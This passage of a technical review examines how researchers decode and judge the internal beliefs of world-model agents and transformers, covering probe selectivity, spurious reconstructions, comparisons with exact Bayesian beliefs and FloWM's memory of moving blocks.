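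By late 2026, agents had surpassed the human baseline in every maze except the largest, where the best agent reached 80% of that baseline. The baseline comes from a single player who recorded ten episodes per maze size. The newer agent builds on R2I, a world model with a memory designed for long sequences, and trained for four times as many steps as Dreamer. R2I alone scored 42.0 in the largest maze. Burchi and colleagues raised this to 54.1 by continuing to train the world model during each test episode on that episode's observations.

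With their method, the agent stores part of what it has learned about the current maze in the weights of its world model, so a decoder that reads only the belief can miss it. Since the weights change throughout the episode, the belief may also come to encode the maze differently from the way the decoder learned to read.

### Testing the decoder on random labels

Hewitt and Liang measured how much a decoder can learn without help from the representation. They decoded each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from ELMo, a language model that represents each word in a sentence as a vector. For their control task, they assigned every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so "cat" might get tag 7 wherever it appears. ELMo can't have learned these tags, because they didn't exist when it was trained. A decoder can produce them only by recognising the word and memorising its tag.

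They define the decoder's selectivity as

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

| Decoder | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One much smaller hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The decoders are almost equally accurate on real tags. But the one with 1,000 hidden units could memorise random tags almost as well as it learned the real ones, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer made memorising harder and barely reduced accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, a popular way to restrain decoders, randomly switches off units during training, but it did not reliably help.

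Selectivity also changed how Hewitt and Liang interpreted results from an untrained network. A linear decoder predicted parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy from an untrained network on top of ELMo's basic word vectors, and with 96.6% accuracy from ELMo's trained second layer. Selectivity differed much more, at 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for the trained layer. Hewitt and Liang infer that the untrained network makes it easy to identify the word, which is often enough to guess its part of speech, while a decoder on the trained layer has to rely more on what the network learned from context.

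A similar test for a maze agent could assign a random colour to each position in a fixed maze. If the decoder named the colours correctly, it would be reading the agent's position from the belief and looking up the colour in a table it had learned. It could draw objects that never move between episodes in the same way. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), low selectivity means that we can't tell whether the decoder relied on the information of interest or on some other feature. It therefore doesn't prove that the decoder drew the objects from its own table.

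Control labels can also test for a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), researchers transplanted internal states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning and trained decoders to predict which transplants would succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a decoder could score well from a state's position alone. One control shuffled the labels among states from the same position, which kept the success rate at each position the same but broke the link between each state and its outcome. All 50 decoders in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

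The same control would suit agents that always start in the same place. A decoder could estimate such an agent's position early in an episode just by recognising the time step. Shuffling the true positions among episodes at the same step would show how well the decoder can do from the time step alone.

Pimentel and colleagues object that the best possible solver of Hewitt and Liang's random-label control task is a pure memoriser, so the task has little in common with real language. For agents, this means that selectivity can expose a decoder that memorises but not one that calculates. The decoder that moves the corridor's enemy one cell per step doesn't need a large table, so it could do very badly on random labels, and therefore appear highly selective, even while it does all the predicting in place of the world model.

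*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a measure that doesn't require tuning the decoder for selectivity. It counts the bits needed to communicate the labels to someone who already has the representations, including the bits needed to describe or train the decoder. A large table of memorised answers therefore takes many bits. Simple arithmetic takes few, so this measure also has trouble detecting a decoder that adds one cell per step.

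### Convincing pictures from shuffled brain data

Image generators make it much harder to judge a reconstruction by eye, and a thorough study of this problem comes from neuroscience. Researchers in that field record a person's brain activity while the person looks at a photograph, then try to reconstruct the photograph from the recording. The brain activity corresponds to the belief, and the photograph to the ground truth. The decoder consists of a translator, which converts the activity into numerical image features, and a generator, which draws a picture from those features.

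*Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) examined two methods that reconstruct what a person saw from their brain activity, using a diffusion model, the kind of system that creates realistic images from text. The methods produced impressive pictures on the dataset their developers had designed them for. On a dataset whose test images came from different categories than the training images, the pictures still looked realistic but were much less accurate. The methods drew a realistic scene even when the person had looked at a simple geometric shape.

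In their most striking test, they separately shuffled the recorded values for each point in the brain among the test photographs, so the data contained no information about which photograph the person had seen. They fed these data to one of the methods, generated five pictures for each photograph, and kept the one most similar to the real photograph, as the method's developers had done. The selected pictures were still convincing.

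Selection is part of the explanation, because picking the best of five pictures means comparing them with the true photograph. This choice can add at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, of information about each photograph, none of it from the brain. The other method's pictures were not selected this way.

The images were also too alike. The dataset covered only about 40 themes, such as giraffes, skiing and tennis, and most test photographs closely resembled some in the training set. A system could therefore produce a good likeness by recognising the theme and using the generator to make a typical example. Shirakawa and colleagues call this a combination of "classification" and "hallucination".

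To test this account, they removed one theme at a time from the translator's training data and checked how often its features for photographs of that theme still pointed to the right theme. The rate was often 0%. Yet the same translator often did better than chance on a standard test, which measures only whether the features are closer to the right photograph than to a randomly chosen one. A translator can therefore tell two scenes apart better than chance while completely failing to identify what is in them.

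#### Why a linear decoder can't leave its training scenes behind

Shirakawa and colleagues also explain mathematically why the translator falls back on familiar themes. A linear decoder trained by ridge regression, a common form of least squares, always produces

ŷ = Σᵢ mᵢ yᵢ

where the yᵢ are the correct outputs in its training data. The input determines only the weights mᵢ. Whatever the brain activity or belief, the output is a mixture of training examples.

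Suppose two tiles in an agent's map were either both walls or both free in every training maze. They will have equal values in every mixture, so the decoder will always draw them alike. If a new maze has a wall in only one of them, the decoder will get at least one tile wrong even if the belief is perfect. More varied training scenes solve this problem. In simulations, Shirakawa and colleagues found that enough variety allowed the decoder to handle new kinds of scenes.

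#### Controls that carry over to agents

The generator can also fail on its own. Shirakawa and colleagues gave it features computed from the true photograph, as if the translation from brain activity had been perfect. The two methods produced images with the right subject but the wrong appearance, while an older, simpler method came close to the original. An experimenter can run the same check on an agent by encoding the true state and passing it to the renderer, so that any remaining error comes from the renderer.

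The shuffling test also applies here, but it is better to give the decoder a complete belief from another episode than to shuffle every number separately. Separate shuffling creates inputs unlike anything the decoder saw in training, and its response to them may be unrepresentative. A belief from another episode is realistic but belongs to the wrong scene. Wijmans and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they decoded past positions from the memory of a different journey. If the picture matches the true scene about equally well with the wrong belief, the match comes from the decoder.

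### Sharp pictures and tidy scenes

Two studies from 2026 show how much a reconstruction's appearance depends on choices made after the world model is finished. In *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning*, Barbeau, Roy and colleagues (2026) trained image decoders on frozen beliefs from LeWM and another world model. They show one unseen example from each of three environments, and the pictures become more accurate as the decoder trains. Since the beliefs were frozen, all of the improvement came from the decoder. Anyone who stopped training early could have blamed the belief for a blurry picture.

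The improvement may come from the decoder getting better at reading the belief, at drawing typical scenes, or both, and the pictures alone don't separate these causes. The environment helps to tell them apart. TwoRoom, one of the three environments, consists of two rooms joined by a doorway, and a decoder can learn to draw any fixed walls without the belief. Kingdom, another of the three, is a grid world that places its characters, obstacles and water at random in every episode. A decoder can learn what a dragon looks like there, but it needs the belief to put the dragon in the right cell of a new layout.

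*Representation World Model* (Yuan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) decodes physical quantities, such as an object's position, from frozen beliefs and has a simulator draw the corresponding scene. This makes the decoded numbers easy to understand, but every scene looks equally sharp, however uncertain the estimate. When the corridor's enemy could be in cell 1 or cell 3, an image decoder would at least draw two faint enemies, but the simulator would draw a solid one at the average position, cell 2.

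The simulator also fills in whatever the decoder doesn't estimate. Yuan and colleagues' decoder doesn't estimate velocities, so a scene drawn from its output can look complete without showing that the belief held any information about motion.

They drew scenes from artificial beliefs too. Their model plans by drawing a straight line between its belief about the present and its belief about the goal, and they decoded points along such lines. The drawn scenes changed smoothly from one end to the other, which they take as a sign that the intermediate beliefs preserve much of the physical state. But a smooth change is partly built into the method. If the decoder D is linear, then for any two beliefs z₁ and z₂ and any fraction α of the way between them,

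D((1 − α)z₁ + αz₂) = (1 − α)D(z₁) + αD(z₂)

If a cube is at 10 cm in one decoded scene and at 20 cm in the other, a linear decoder will always put it at 15 cm for the halfway belief. This holds only approximately for Yuan and colleagues' decoder, which was a small nonlinear network. Their numerical scores are better evidence because they measure how closely the decoded intermediate states match the true ones from recorded episodes, and accuracy was close to that for ordinary beliefs. But if the cube really moved steadily from 10 to 20 cm, decoding the two ends and averaging the positions would also score well. Comparing the intermediate beliefs with that average would show whether they contain anything more.

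## When is a mismatch with the ground truth not an error?

Even a decoder that adds no information will sometimes produce a scene that differs from the real one, because the agent has not seen enough to know the truth. In the four-cell corridor, after one unseen step, the enemy was equally likely to be in cell 1 or cell 3. An agent that gave each cell a probability of one half made no mistake, wherever the enemy is. Being certain of cell 1 would be a mistake even if the enemy is there, because nothing in the agent's history justified that certainty and it would be wrong in half of all such episodes.

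A learned belief should be compared with the exact belief given the agent's history, not with the true state, which is only a single draw from that exact belief. If a decoder predicts the true state better than the exact belief does over many unseen episodes, it must be getting information from somewhere other than the agent's history.

### Grey ghosts and blank pictures

Suppose an object is in the left cell with probability 0.7 and the right cell with probability 0.3, given everything the agent has seen. A picture gives each cell a brightness, where 1 means "object here" and 0 means "empty". The table gives the squared error, summed over the two cells, for four ways of drawing this belief.

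| Picture (left, right) | Error if the object is left | Error if it is right | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two grey ghosts (0.7, 0.3) | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| Crisp guess (1, 0) | 0 | 2 | 0.60 |
| One cell drawn at random from the belief | 0.60 | 1.40 | 0.84 |
| Empty picture (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

A decoder trained on squared error will learn to draw a faint object in each place the object might be, as with the two faint enemies in the corridor. This picture won't match the true scene, because it shows something where there is nothing and draws the real object too pale, but it has the lowest expected error of any picture.

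Some of the expected error is unavoidable. Let q be the picture, b the exact belief, and s the true scene, with a 1 in the object's cell and 0 elsewhere. Averaging over the scenes that b allows gives

E‖q − s‖² = ‖q − b‖² + (1 − Σᵢ bᵢ²)

Here the last part is 1 − (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.42 for every picture. Only the first part, the distance between the picture and the exact belief, counts as the agent's error. It is 0 for the grey ghosts and 0.18 for the crisp guess.

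If one object is equally likely to be in any of 100 cells, the picture with the lowest expected error has a brightness of 0.01 everywhere. Its expected error is 0.99, compared with 1 for an empty picture, and both pictures look blank. An object that could be anywhere therefore looks like one the agent has forgotten or never knew existed. If the object is present in only half of all episodes, an agent that knows it is present should give each cell 0.01, and an agent with no information should give each cell 0.005. On a screen with 256 levels of grey, these are levels 3 and 1.

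An agent can also learn a lot about the object without its squared error falling much. If it rules out 90 of the 100 cells, the lowest possible squared error falls only from 0.99 to 0.90.

### Probability tables and sampled scenes

A table of probabilities, scored with the cross-entropy loss, shows the difference much better. The exact belief has a loss of log₂ 100 (6.6 bits) when all 100 cells are possible and log₂ 10 (3.3 bits) when ten are left. The table can also include an entry for "not present" to distinguish an absent object from one whose position is unknown.

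Researchers lose much of the information in a belief if they keep only the most probable cell. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) decoded the position of a language-model agent on a grid with 39 walkable cells. Before the model reasoned about its next move, the most probable cell was correct in 34.8% of cases, against 2.56% by chance, and it was at most one step from the true position in 95.5% of cases. If an agent's history leaves three neighbouring cells equally likely, even a guess based on the exact belief is right only a third of the time. An accuracy of 34.8% could therefore reflect justified uncertainty, an imprecise belief or a weak decoder, and only a comparison with the exact belief would distinguish between these.

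Tables can also miss how objects' positions are related, because they usually treat each object separately. Suppose a key and a chest are either both in the left room or both in the right room, with equal probability. The two tables give each room 50% for the key and 50% for the chest, just as they would if the two positions were independent. A single table of all combinations would capture the relationship, but with ten objects and 100 cells it would need 100¹⁰ entries.

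The alternative is to sample several complete scenes from the same belief, as Gregor and colleagues did for their outdoor terrain. About half of the scenes would show the key and the chest on the left, half would show them on the right, and none would put them on opposite sides. Each scene is crisp, and the uncertainty appears as differences between scenes.

Scoring one such scene against the truth would be a mistake. In the two-cell example, a random draw from the exact belief has an expected error of 0.84, which is twice that of the grey ghosts and higher than that of the crisp guess. Each possibility should instead appear with the right frequency across many draws. A handful of draws may not be enough to check this, because five draws miss the right-hand cell altogether 17% of the time.

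### Agents that cannot yet know where they are

Guo and colleagues used probability tables to test whether learned beliefs reflect uncertainty. In the simplest case, an agent moved and turned at random in a square gridworld and saw only the 5 × 5 cells around it. They trained its belief using the contrastive objective with actions, looking up to 30 steps ahead. A separate decoder assigned a probability to every combination of position and heading.

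At first the agent saw only empty floor, and the decoded belief covered much of the room. It shrank slowly as the agent's moves ruled out some starting points. For example, an agent that has walked four cells forward cannot have started next to the wall it was facing. At step 32 the top wall came into view, and the belief immediately narrowed to three neighbouring states. The agent needed another 20 steps to identify the right one. If the three were equally likely, a correct belief at step 32 would have put two thirds of its probability on the two wrong states.

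A 3D environment with two parallel hallways gave a similar result. The agent started in one of them at random and could not tell which one until it was near the exit. Unlike in other environments, the decoder was not given the starting position. The decoded belief included both hallways until the agent could look out, then settled on the right one. This held for all three training objectives, including frame prediction, which can represent only the average of the possible next frames. A decoder can therefore recover two separate alternatives from a network's belief even when the network's own predicted images are blurred averages.

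The even split at the start is weak evidence by itself. A decoder trained on true positions learns how often each position occurs given the learned belief, so even if the belief contained no information, the decoder would give each hallway a probability of one half. It can't distinguish what the agent could not have known from what it has forgotten. The later changes are better evidence. The probability moved to the right hallway when the agent looked out, and to three states when it saw the wall, so the belief must at least have registered each new observation, and may have combined it with earlier ones.

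Seeing that a place is empty is also evidence about where an object is. In the room with two teleporting objects, when the agent had found only one, the decoded belief about the other already excluded places the agent had seen to be empty. The decoder divided this room into 36 cells. If the second object is equally likely to be in any of the 35 cells that the first doesn't occupy, each of those cells starts with a probability of 2.9%. After the agent has seen 14 of them empty, the probability of each of the remaining 21 rises to 4.8%. A greyscale picture of these probabilities would barely change, but the loss of the exact belief falls from 5.1 to 4.4 bits.

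The near-symmetric room is harder to judge. It measured 9 × 10 units, and only faint pulses of light travelling along the walls distinguished its sides. The decoded beliefs often put probability on several positions that matched under the room's symmetry. Guo and colleagues attribute most of the higher position losses in this room to that ambiguity. The size of these losses makes that plausible, since an even split between two positions gives a loss of ln 2, or 0.69, and the three best networks had losses between 0.48 and 0.69.

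But this uncertainty was not fully justified, because an ideal observer would have used the pulses to work out which way it was facing, and the networks did not do so consistently. The pictures look much like those from the hallways, where an even split was the best possible answer, so we have to know what the observations contained to tell the two cases apart.

These examples come from individual episodes, and Guo and colleagues judged them by eye rather than comparing the decoded probabilities with the exact belief.

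### Networks next to the exact belief

Others have made that comparison in environments small enough to compute the exact belief with Bayes' rule. Lambrechts and colleagues measured 6.5 out of a possible 6.67 bits in the T-shaped maze, but that maze doesn't test how well an agent represents uncertainty. The agent's moves there always succeed, so the exact belief always assigns probability 1 to one of 102 states, which is why the maximum is log₂ 102, or 6.67 bits.

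In a second version, the agent moved in a random direction 30% of the time, so it could no longer be sure how far along the corridor it was. The best agents still held at least 4.5 bits of information about the exact belief, and agents with more information tended to earn more reward (rank correlation 0.64). But a scrambled code can hold just as much information, so the measure doesn't show that anyone could read the probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 from the network's vector.

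*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) plots the internal states of reward-trained agents beside the beliefs of a Bayes-optimal agent in small tasks, such as choosing between two slot machines. It concludes that adding a predictive objective helps agents represent Bayes-optimal beliefs in an interpretable way.

#### Decoding the probabilities themselves

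In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained their decoder to predict the exact belief instead of the true state. This removes the unavoidable part of the error, so a perfect agent with a perfect decoder would have zero error.

A hidden Markov model has a hidden state that changes at random and emits a symbol at each step, which makes it a POMDP without actions. In the experiments, transformers, the type of network behind language models, were trained to predict the next symbol in sequences generated by such models. The first process, Mess3, has three hidden states. An exact belief about the current state consists of three probabilities that add up to one, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each new symbol moves the point, and the points that can occur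 form a fractal.

A linear decoder trained on only 20% of the inputs recovered this fractal on held-out data from the 64 numbers in the network's final layer. When the researchers shuffled the exact beliefs among the inputs, the decoder placed every point at the centre of the triangle, which corresponds to the blank picture.

In Mess3, the next-symbol probabilities already determine the belief, so the network might have represented only those. The second process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. There are 36 distinct beliefs about its hidden state, and many give the same forecast for the next bit but different forecasts for later ones. Distances between the decoded beliefs closely followed the distances between exact beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and only loosely followed those between next-bit forecasts (R² = 0.31).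 The network therefore represented more than the next-bit probabilities, including differences between beliefs that affect only later bits.

No single layer contained all of the beliefs, though. The decoder found them only when it received every layer at once, so a researcher who decoded only the final layer would have wrongly concluded that the network had lost them.

#### Mismatches with a known cause

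Small networks of this kind also show that a representation can depart from the exact belief for reasons other than a faulty world model. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) examined a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3. The final output closely matched the exact beliefs, but halfway through the layer, after the attention step that collects information from earlier symbols, they found a different fractal.

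The shape of the mismatch halfway through the layer is predictable from how attention works. Attention adds up a separate correction for each earlier symbol, while Bayes' rule in effect multiplies the evidence. Suppose a hidden state is equally likely to be X or Y and never changes, and two independent symbols would each raise the probability of X from 0.5 to 0.9. Adding the corrections gives 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.3, which is too large to be a probability. Bayes' rule gives odds of 81 to 1, or a probability of 0.988. The rest of the layer turns the added result into something close to the Bayesian one, so a decoder attached at the halfway point would show an error that the network is about to correct.

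Some mismatch may also remain however long training lasts. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 transformers on Mess3 for ten times as many steps as Shai and colleagues used. The error of the decoded beliefs kept falling, roughly as a power law. In one network trained ten times longer still, the error stopped falling, rose somewhat and began to level off. A transformer of finite size can't represent the exact belief, and Farrugia-Roberts suggests that the network was settling on a nearby approximation that it can represent. The evidence for this explanation is a single run and a simple model that matches only the general shape of the curve.

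The type of network matters too. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, 2025) reports that small transformers matched exact probabilities to within a thousandth of a bit. In the same paper, LSTMs, a common kind of recurrent network, could accumulate evidence about something fixed but could not carry a belief forward through random changes. LSTMs also held less information than the other recurrent networks in Lambrechts and colleagues' mazes, where the agent has to keep track of its own position.

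Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, asked whether a network can also infer which kind of rule produced its data. Their transformer's uncertainty, measured as entropy, was within 0.01 bits of the exact answer's. Entropy alone is a lenient test, because an agent that swapped the 0.7 and the 0.3 in the two-cell example would have the right entropy but the wrong belief. In one comparison of two rules, they also checked the probabilities and found an average error below 0.001. Leading general-purpose language models were about 55 times as far from the exact answer, though Dalal and colleagues had only partial access to those models' probabilities and treat the figure as rough.

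#### Language models that meet a process for the first time

The exact belief assumes full knowledge of the environment's rules. This assumption is reasonable for a network trained on millions of sequences from one process, but not for a network that has just encountered the process. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six existing language models on sequences of 20,000 symbols from 40 hidden Markov models. The language models had to work out the rules from the sequence while tracking the hidden state.

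The models' predictions improved quickly over the first 5,000 to 10,000 symbols and then levelled off. From symbol 15,000 on, linear decoders recovered the exact beliefs with R² values between 0.83 and 0.99 in the best layer. Early in the sequence, the decoded beliefs were visibly coarser. A model that hasn't yet learned how the hidden state moves can't compute the exact belief, so not all of this coarseness should count as a tracking failure.

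High R² values are weaker evidence here than they seem, because part of the score comes from structure that almost any record of recent symbols would provide. For three of the four families of processes, decoders also scored surprisingly well on sequences in which each symbol depended at most on the one before it. It is more convincing that the advantage of the real sequences over these simplified ones was larger for the processes where theory predicted a larger advantage. Balcells and colleagues also chose processes that the models could predict well, so their results don't show how often language models form such beliefs.

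### When nobody can compute the exact belief

All these processes have very few hidden states; the ones Shai and colleagues use have between three and five. They point out that exact beliefs become intractable to compute as the process and the history grow, and that a full belief about a board game or natural language would have more dimensions than the network has room for. The network would have to compress that belief, and no theory yet specifies the correct compressed form to compare the network's representation with.

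If the rules are known but there are too many states to compute the exact belief, a particle filter can approximate it. The filter keeps many guessed states, called particles. At each step it moves every particle according to the transition function, then keeps more copies of those that make the observation likely. The share of particles in a region approximates the probability that the true state is there.

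Lambrechts and colleagues used this method for an agent that walks across a mountain and senses only its altitude, with noise. In a harder version, the agent also didn't know which way it was facing. Reward rose sharply as the network's information about the particles increased from 2.5 to 4.5 bits. These figures are estimates, because the particles approximate the belief and another neural network estimates the information.

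Another substitute is a reference network trained directly on the true state, which Amos et al. and Pasukonis et al. both used. If it fails where the agent's belief fails, we still can't tell whether the mismatch is an error, because the state may have been unknowable or the reference network may have been too weak.

One can also test whether the decoder's probabilities match the observed frequencies over many episodes. For example, an object should be present in 70% of the cases in which the decoder gave it a probability of 70%. This test detects overconfidence but not forgetting. An agent that has forgotten where an object is still passes perfectly if its decoder always gives each of the 100 cells 1%.

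#### Several versions of an unseen room

In a real house, nobody knows the transition probabilities or how likely a sofa is to be behind a given door. *3D-Belief* (Yin, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a world model for such places, which samples complete 3D scenes based on the images an agent has seen so far. The model keeps and extends the observed part of each scene. It replaces the imagined part after every new observation, because the old version may conflict with the new evidence. Sampling several scenes gives several versions of what may be out of view.

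For places the agent has seen, Yin and colleagues compare each image the model draws with the true one. For unseen places, where many answers are plausible, they instead compare the overall statistics of the drawn images with those of real images. On this second measure, where lower is better, their model scored 47.2 in simulated houses, against 72.8 for the better of two competitors.

The second score doesn't penalize the model for details that its observations leave undetermined, but it is a much weaker test than comparison with the exact belief. A model could score well by generating any realistic room, regardless of its observations. The score also doesn't check whether the possibilities appear in the right proportions, for example whether a bed appears in seven of ten scenes when the visible part of the room makes a bed 70% likely.

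Another of their tests shows how strongly a score depends on what was visible. The model had to complete a partly hidden object, and an automatic recognition check was then run on the result. For the same model, the check succeeded in 16.5% of cases when 5% of the object was visible and in 93.0% when 55% was visible. A researcher who had only the first figure might have blamed the world model for a low score caused by a lack of evidence.

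Several versions of the scene also seem more useful than one. An agent searching a house for an object imagined the views along different paths in each version and chose the most promising path. It found the object in 45.8% of episodes when it used several versions and in 35.1% when it used one. Chance may explain part of the gap, since the 95% interval for a related score in the same task is about 15 points wide. The model also assumes that nothing in the house moves.

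For language models reading ordinary text, there is no agreed list of hidden states. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) therefore searched Gemma-2-9B for the shapes that beliefs should form, such as triangles with one corner per hidden state. The search found 13 candidates, but a group of features can span a triangle by accident, without the position inside it helping to predict anything. Only three candidates had a highly significant predictive advantage near the corners, and four had one in the interior, where a belief would be uncertain. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

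## Can the agent follow things that move while out of view?

An agent can remember a wall by keeping its record of the wall unchanged, but a record of a moving object is out of date after one step, so the world model has to keep simulating the object's movement while it is out of view. Reconstructing unseen moving objects therefore tests the agent's model of dynamics as well as its memory. Sahni and Isbell's random-window memory failed to reconstruct them, leaving streaks where they had last appeared.

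Many memory tests don't include things that move while out of view. *On Memory* (Laird and Clark, 2025) compared 20 ways of giving a transformer-based world model a longer memory, but it used Memory Maze, whose walls and objects never move.

In *Flow Equivariant World Models*, Lillemark, Huang and colleagues (2026) show that a model can predict stationary objects well but do much worse when objects move. Their model, FloWM, keeps several copies of a map, each moving at its own velocity. They also trained a version with only a stationary copy and measured the squared error over 70 predicted camera frames. In a room of stationary blocks, the simpler version had slightly lower error than the full model (0.00079 against 0.00086). When the blocks moved, its error was 12.6 times the full model's (0.0076 against 0.0006).

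### A room of sliding blocks

McMillen and Yilmaz used the room with moving blocks to examine what FloWM's memory contains. The walls are 16 cells apart, and six blocks of different colours slide one cell per step along one axis and bounce off the walls. The agent moves one cell or turns 90° at a time, and its camera has a 60° field of view. FloWM gets 70 steps with camera frames and then 70 with actions alone. In the second 70, a decoder has to predict each block's exact cell. About four in five predictions concern blocks that are out of view.

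Each cell of FloWM's map holds 256 learned features. There are five copies of the map, one stationary and four that move one cell per step in the four directions of the grid. In simplified form, the copy M with velocity v changes as follows:

Mₜ₊₁(v) = Aₜ⁻¹ · Sᵥ · U(Mₜ(v), oₜ)

U writes the frame o into the cells in view. Sᵥ shifts each copy by its velocity, and Aₜ⁻¹ moves all the copies against the agent's motion, so the map stays centred on the agent. A small learned layer also mixes the copies and neighbouring cells, so a block that bounces can pass from the right-moving copy to the left-moving one.

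Suppose the agent sees a block sliding to the right and FloWM writes the block's features into the right-moving copy. If the agent then looks away for four steps, the features move four cells further right. The designers built in this shift, so FloWM didn't have to learn that blocks keep moving, but it did have to learn to recognise each block's velocity and handle bounces.

For comparison, McMillen and Yilmaz built a tracker that stores each block's position and velocity as numbers. The simulator gives the tracker the pixels that belong to each visible block and the block's position, with an error of about one pixel. It also provides the positions of the walls and, for scoring, the identity of each block. FloWM must infer everything from images, so the tracker is a reference point and not a fair competitor.

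The tracker uses a Kalman filter, a standard method that weighs each new measurement against a prediction. While a block is unseen and doesn't bounce, the tracker extrapolates from the last estimates of its position x̂ and velocity v̂:

x̂ₜ₊ₖ = x̂ₜ + k · v̂ₜ

A velocity error of 0.05 cells per step grows to half a cell after k = 10 unseen steps, which often puts the block in the wrong cell. Without a correction for this error, the tracker found only 47% of out-of-view blocks. McMillen and Yilmaz therefore had the tracker round the speed along each axis to 0 or 1, the only speeds in these videos, which raised the result to 91%.

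### Where is a block's position stored?

FloWM never stores a position as a number, so McMillen and Yilmaz trained two kinds of decoder on its frozen memory. One applies the same linear formula to every cell, scoring it from its own features in the five copies, and has 1,282 parameters per block colour. The other is a convolutional network that takes the whole grid as input and has 7.06 million parameters per colour, more than half as many as FloWM itself.

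| Memory and decoder | Blocks in view | Blocks out of view |
|---|---|---|
| FloWM, one cell at a time | 95.7% | 66.1% |
| FloWM, whole grid | 96.5% | 88.6% |
| Tracker, no decoder needed | 90.9% | 90.8% |

"In view" here means that the block is inside the camera's field of view at that step, although the agent receives no frame.

The one-cell decoder can't move a block between cells, because it scores each cell using only that cell's features. When it succeeds, the block's features must already be in the right cell. FloWM itself has therefore moved the features of about two thirds of the out-of-view blocks to the right cell.

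The whole-grid decoder gets another 22 percentage points, about a quarter of its correct answers. For these blocks, the memory contains useful information, but the decoder has to combine neighbouring cells or use a nonlinear formula to extract a position. For example, if a block's features had continued past a wall instead of bouncing, a decoder with access to both the features and the wall might compute the correct position. McMillen and Yilmaz don't test for this case. Their decoders differ in both input size and complexity, so the comparison can't show which difference matters. A nonlinear one-cell decoder would help separate the two.

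The whole-grid decoder is also large enough to memorise its training examples, which is the ability Hewitt and Liang's control tasks measure. When McMillen and Yilmaz trained it on videos with more varied motion, it found 93% of blocks in those videos but only 6.2% in new ones. The 88.6% above comes from new videos, so memorising the training videos can't explain it.

Lillemark and colleagues reported an accuracy of 96% with a whole-grid decoder but hadn't released its code. McMillen and Yilmaz rebuilt the decoder from the description, and their version reached 90.2% over all blocks. The rebuilt decoder may therefore account for part of the shortfall in accuracy on blocks that are out of view.

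Lillemark and colleagues also decoded two diffusion-based video models trained on the same room and got less than 1% right. These decoders read only one middle layer, so they could have missed information in other layers, as single-layer decoders did in Shai and colleagues' experiments. But blocks also disappeared from the models' predicted frames and new ones appeared, so poor decoders are probably not the only reason for the low accuracy.

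### How FloWM's own pictures raise its score

The agent observes nothing during the 70 steps without frames, so whether a block is in view should not affect the score. It barely affects the tracker's score, but FloWM scores 8 points higher on blocks in view with the whole-grid decoder, and nearly 30 points higher with the one-cell decoder.

One possible reason is that the agent saw the blocks in view more recently. McMillen and Yilmaz checked this by comparing blocks last seen the same number of steps earlier. FloWM's advantage with the whole-grid decoder was still 7.5 points (95% interval 6.7 to 8.4), while the tracker's was −0.1.

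They attribute the advantage to what they call write-back. When there is no camera frame, FloWM draws the frame it predicts and writes it into the cells in view, as it would a real one. The picture comes from the memory and the agent's actions, so it can't add evidence about where the blocks are, but it can make existing information easier to decode. For example, a block's features may have spread over two neighbouring cells. If FloWM draws one sharp block in the likelier cell and stores that picture, a decoder will find the block more easily, but if the drawing is wrong, FloWM stores the mistake just as clearly.

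Accuracy rose from 89.6% to 94.2% when a block entered the field of view, while the tracker's stayed at 90.5%. McMillen and Yilmaz also decoded the memory just before each write, and accuracy was lower even for blocks that stayed in view. But they had trained the decoder on memories saved after the write, so it may have done worse on the earlier ones because they differed from its training data. The size of the write-back's effect is still uncertain.

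### Long gaps and single sightings

FloWM's accuracy on things out of view was 96% two to four steps after the last sighting, about 90% after 10 to 99 steps, and 82% after 100 or more. The tracker started at 97% and was 6 points more accurate than FloWM at 10 to 19 steps, but it fell to 72% after 100 or more, 10 points below FloWM.

Much of the tracker's deficit at long gaps comes from blocks that the agent saw only once. One sighting gives the tracker a position but no velocity, so it leaves the block where it was or mistakes another block for it. The tracker found 0.6% of such blocks at these gaps, while FloWM found 30%. When FloWM's answer for such a block matched one of the four possible directions of travel, the direction was right 89% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

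McMillen and Yilmaz haven't identified the cue. It may be the absence of a second sighting. If the agent stands still and sees a block at the left edge of its view, the block should still be visible one step later if it is moving right. An empty view then suggests that the block moved left, just as the empty cell in the four-cell corridor revealed the enemy's heading. The tracker doesn't use a block's absence as evidence. A block also had to cover at least 12 pixels to count as seen, so the cue could instead be a faint glimpse in the frame before or after.

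Most of the tracker's other late errors come from confusing one block with another. While a block is out of view, the tracker can assign a sighting of another block to its record, which shifts the stored position away from the hidden block. McMillen and Yilmaz came up with both explanations after seeing the results, so the explanations are less secure than the main comparison.

Bouncing was also difficult to learn. A learned rule replaced the tracker's exact reflection and was trained to reduce the squared error in a block's position when it reappeared. For blocks whose speed the tracker had already settled, the rule learned to stop them at the wall. Squared error again favoured the average of the possible outcomes, and stopping is the average of turning back and continuing, although no real block does it. The tracker then matched sightings of other blocks to the stationary record. With the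 learned rule, 19% to 26% of matches joined a sighting to the wrong block, compared with 17.5% with no bounce rule.

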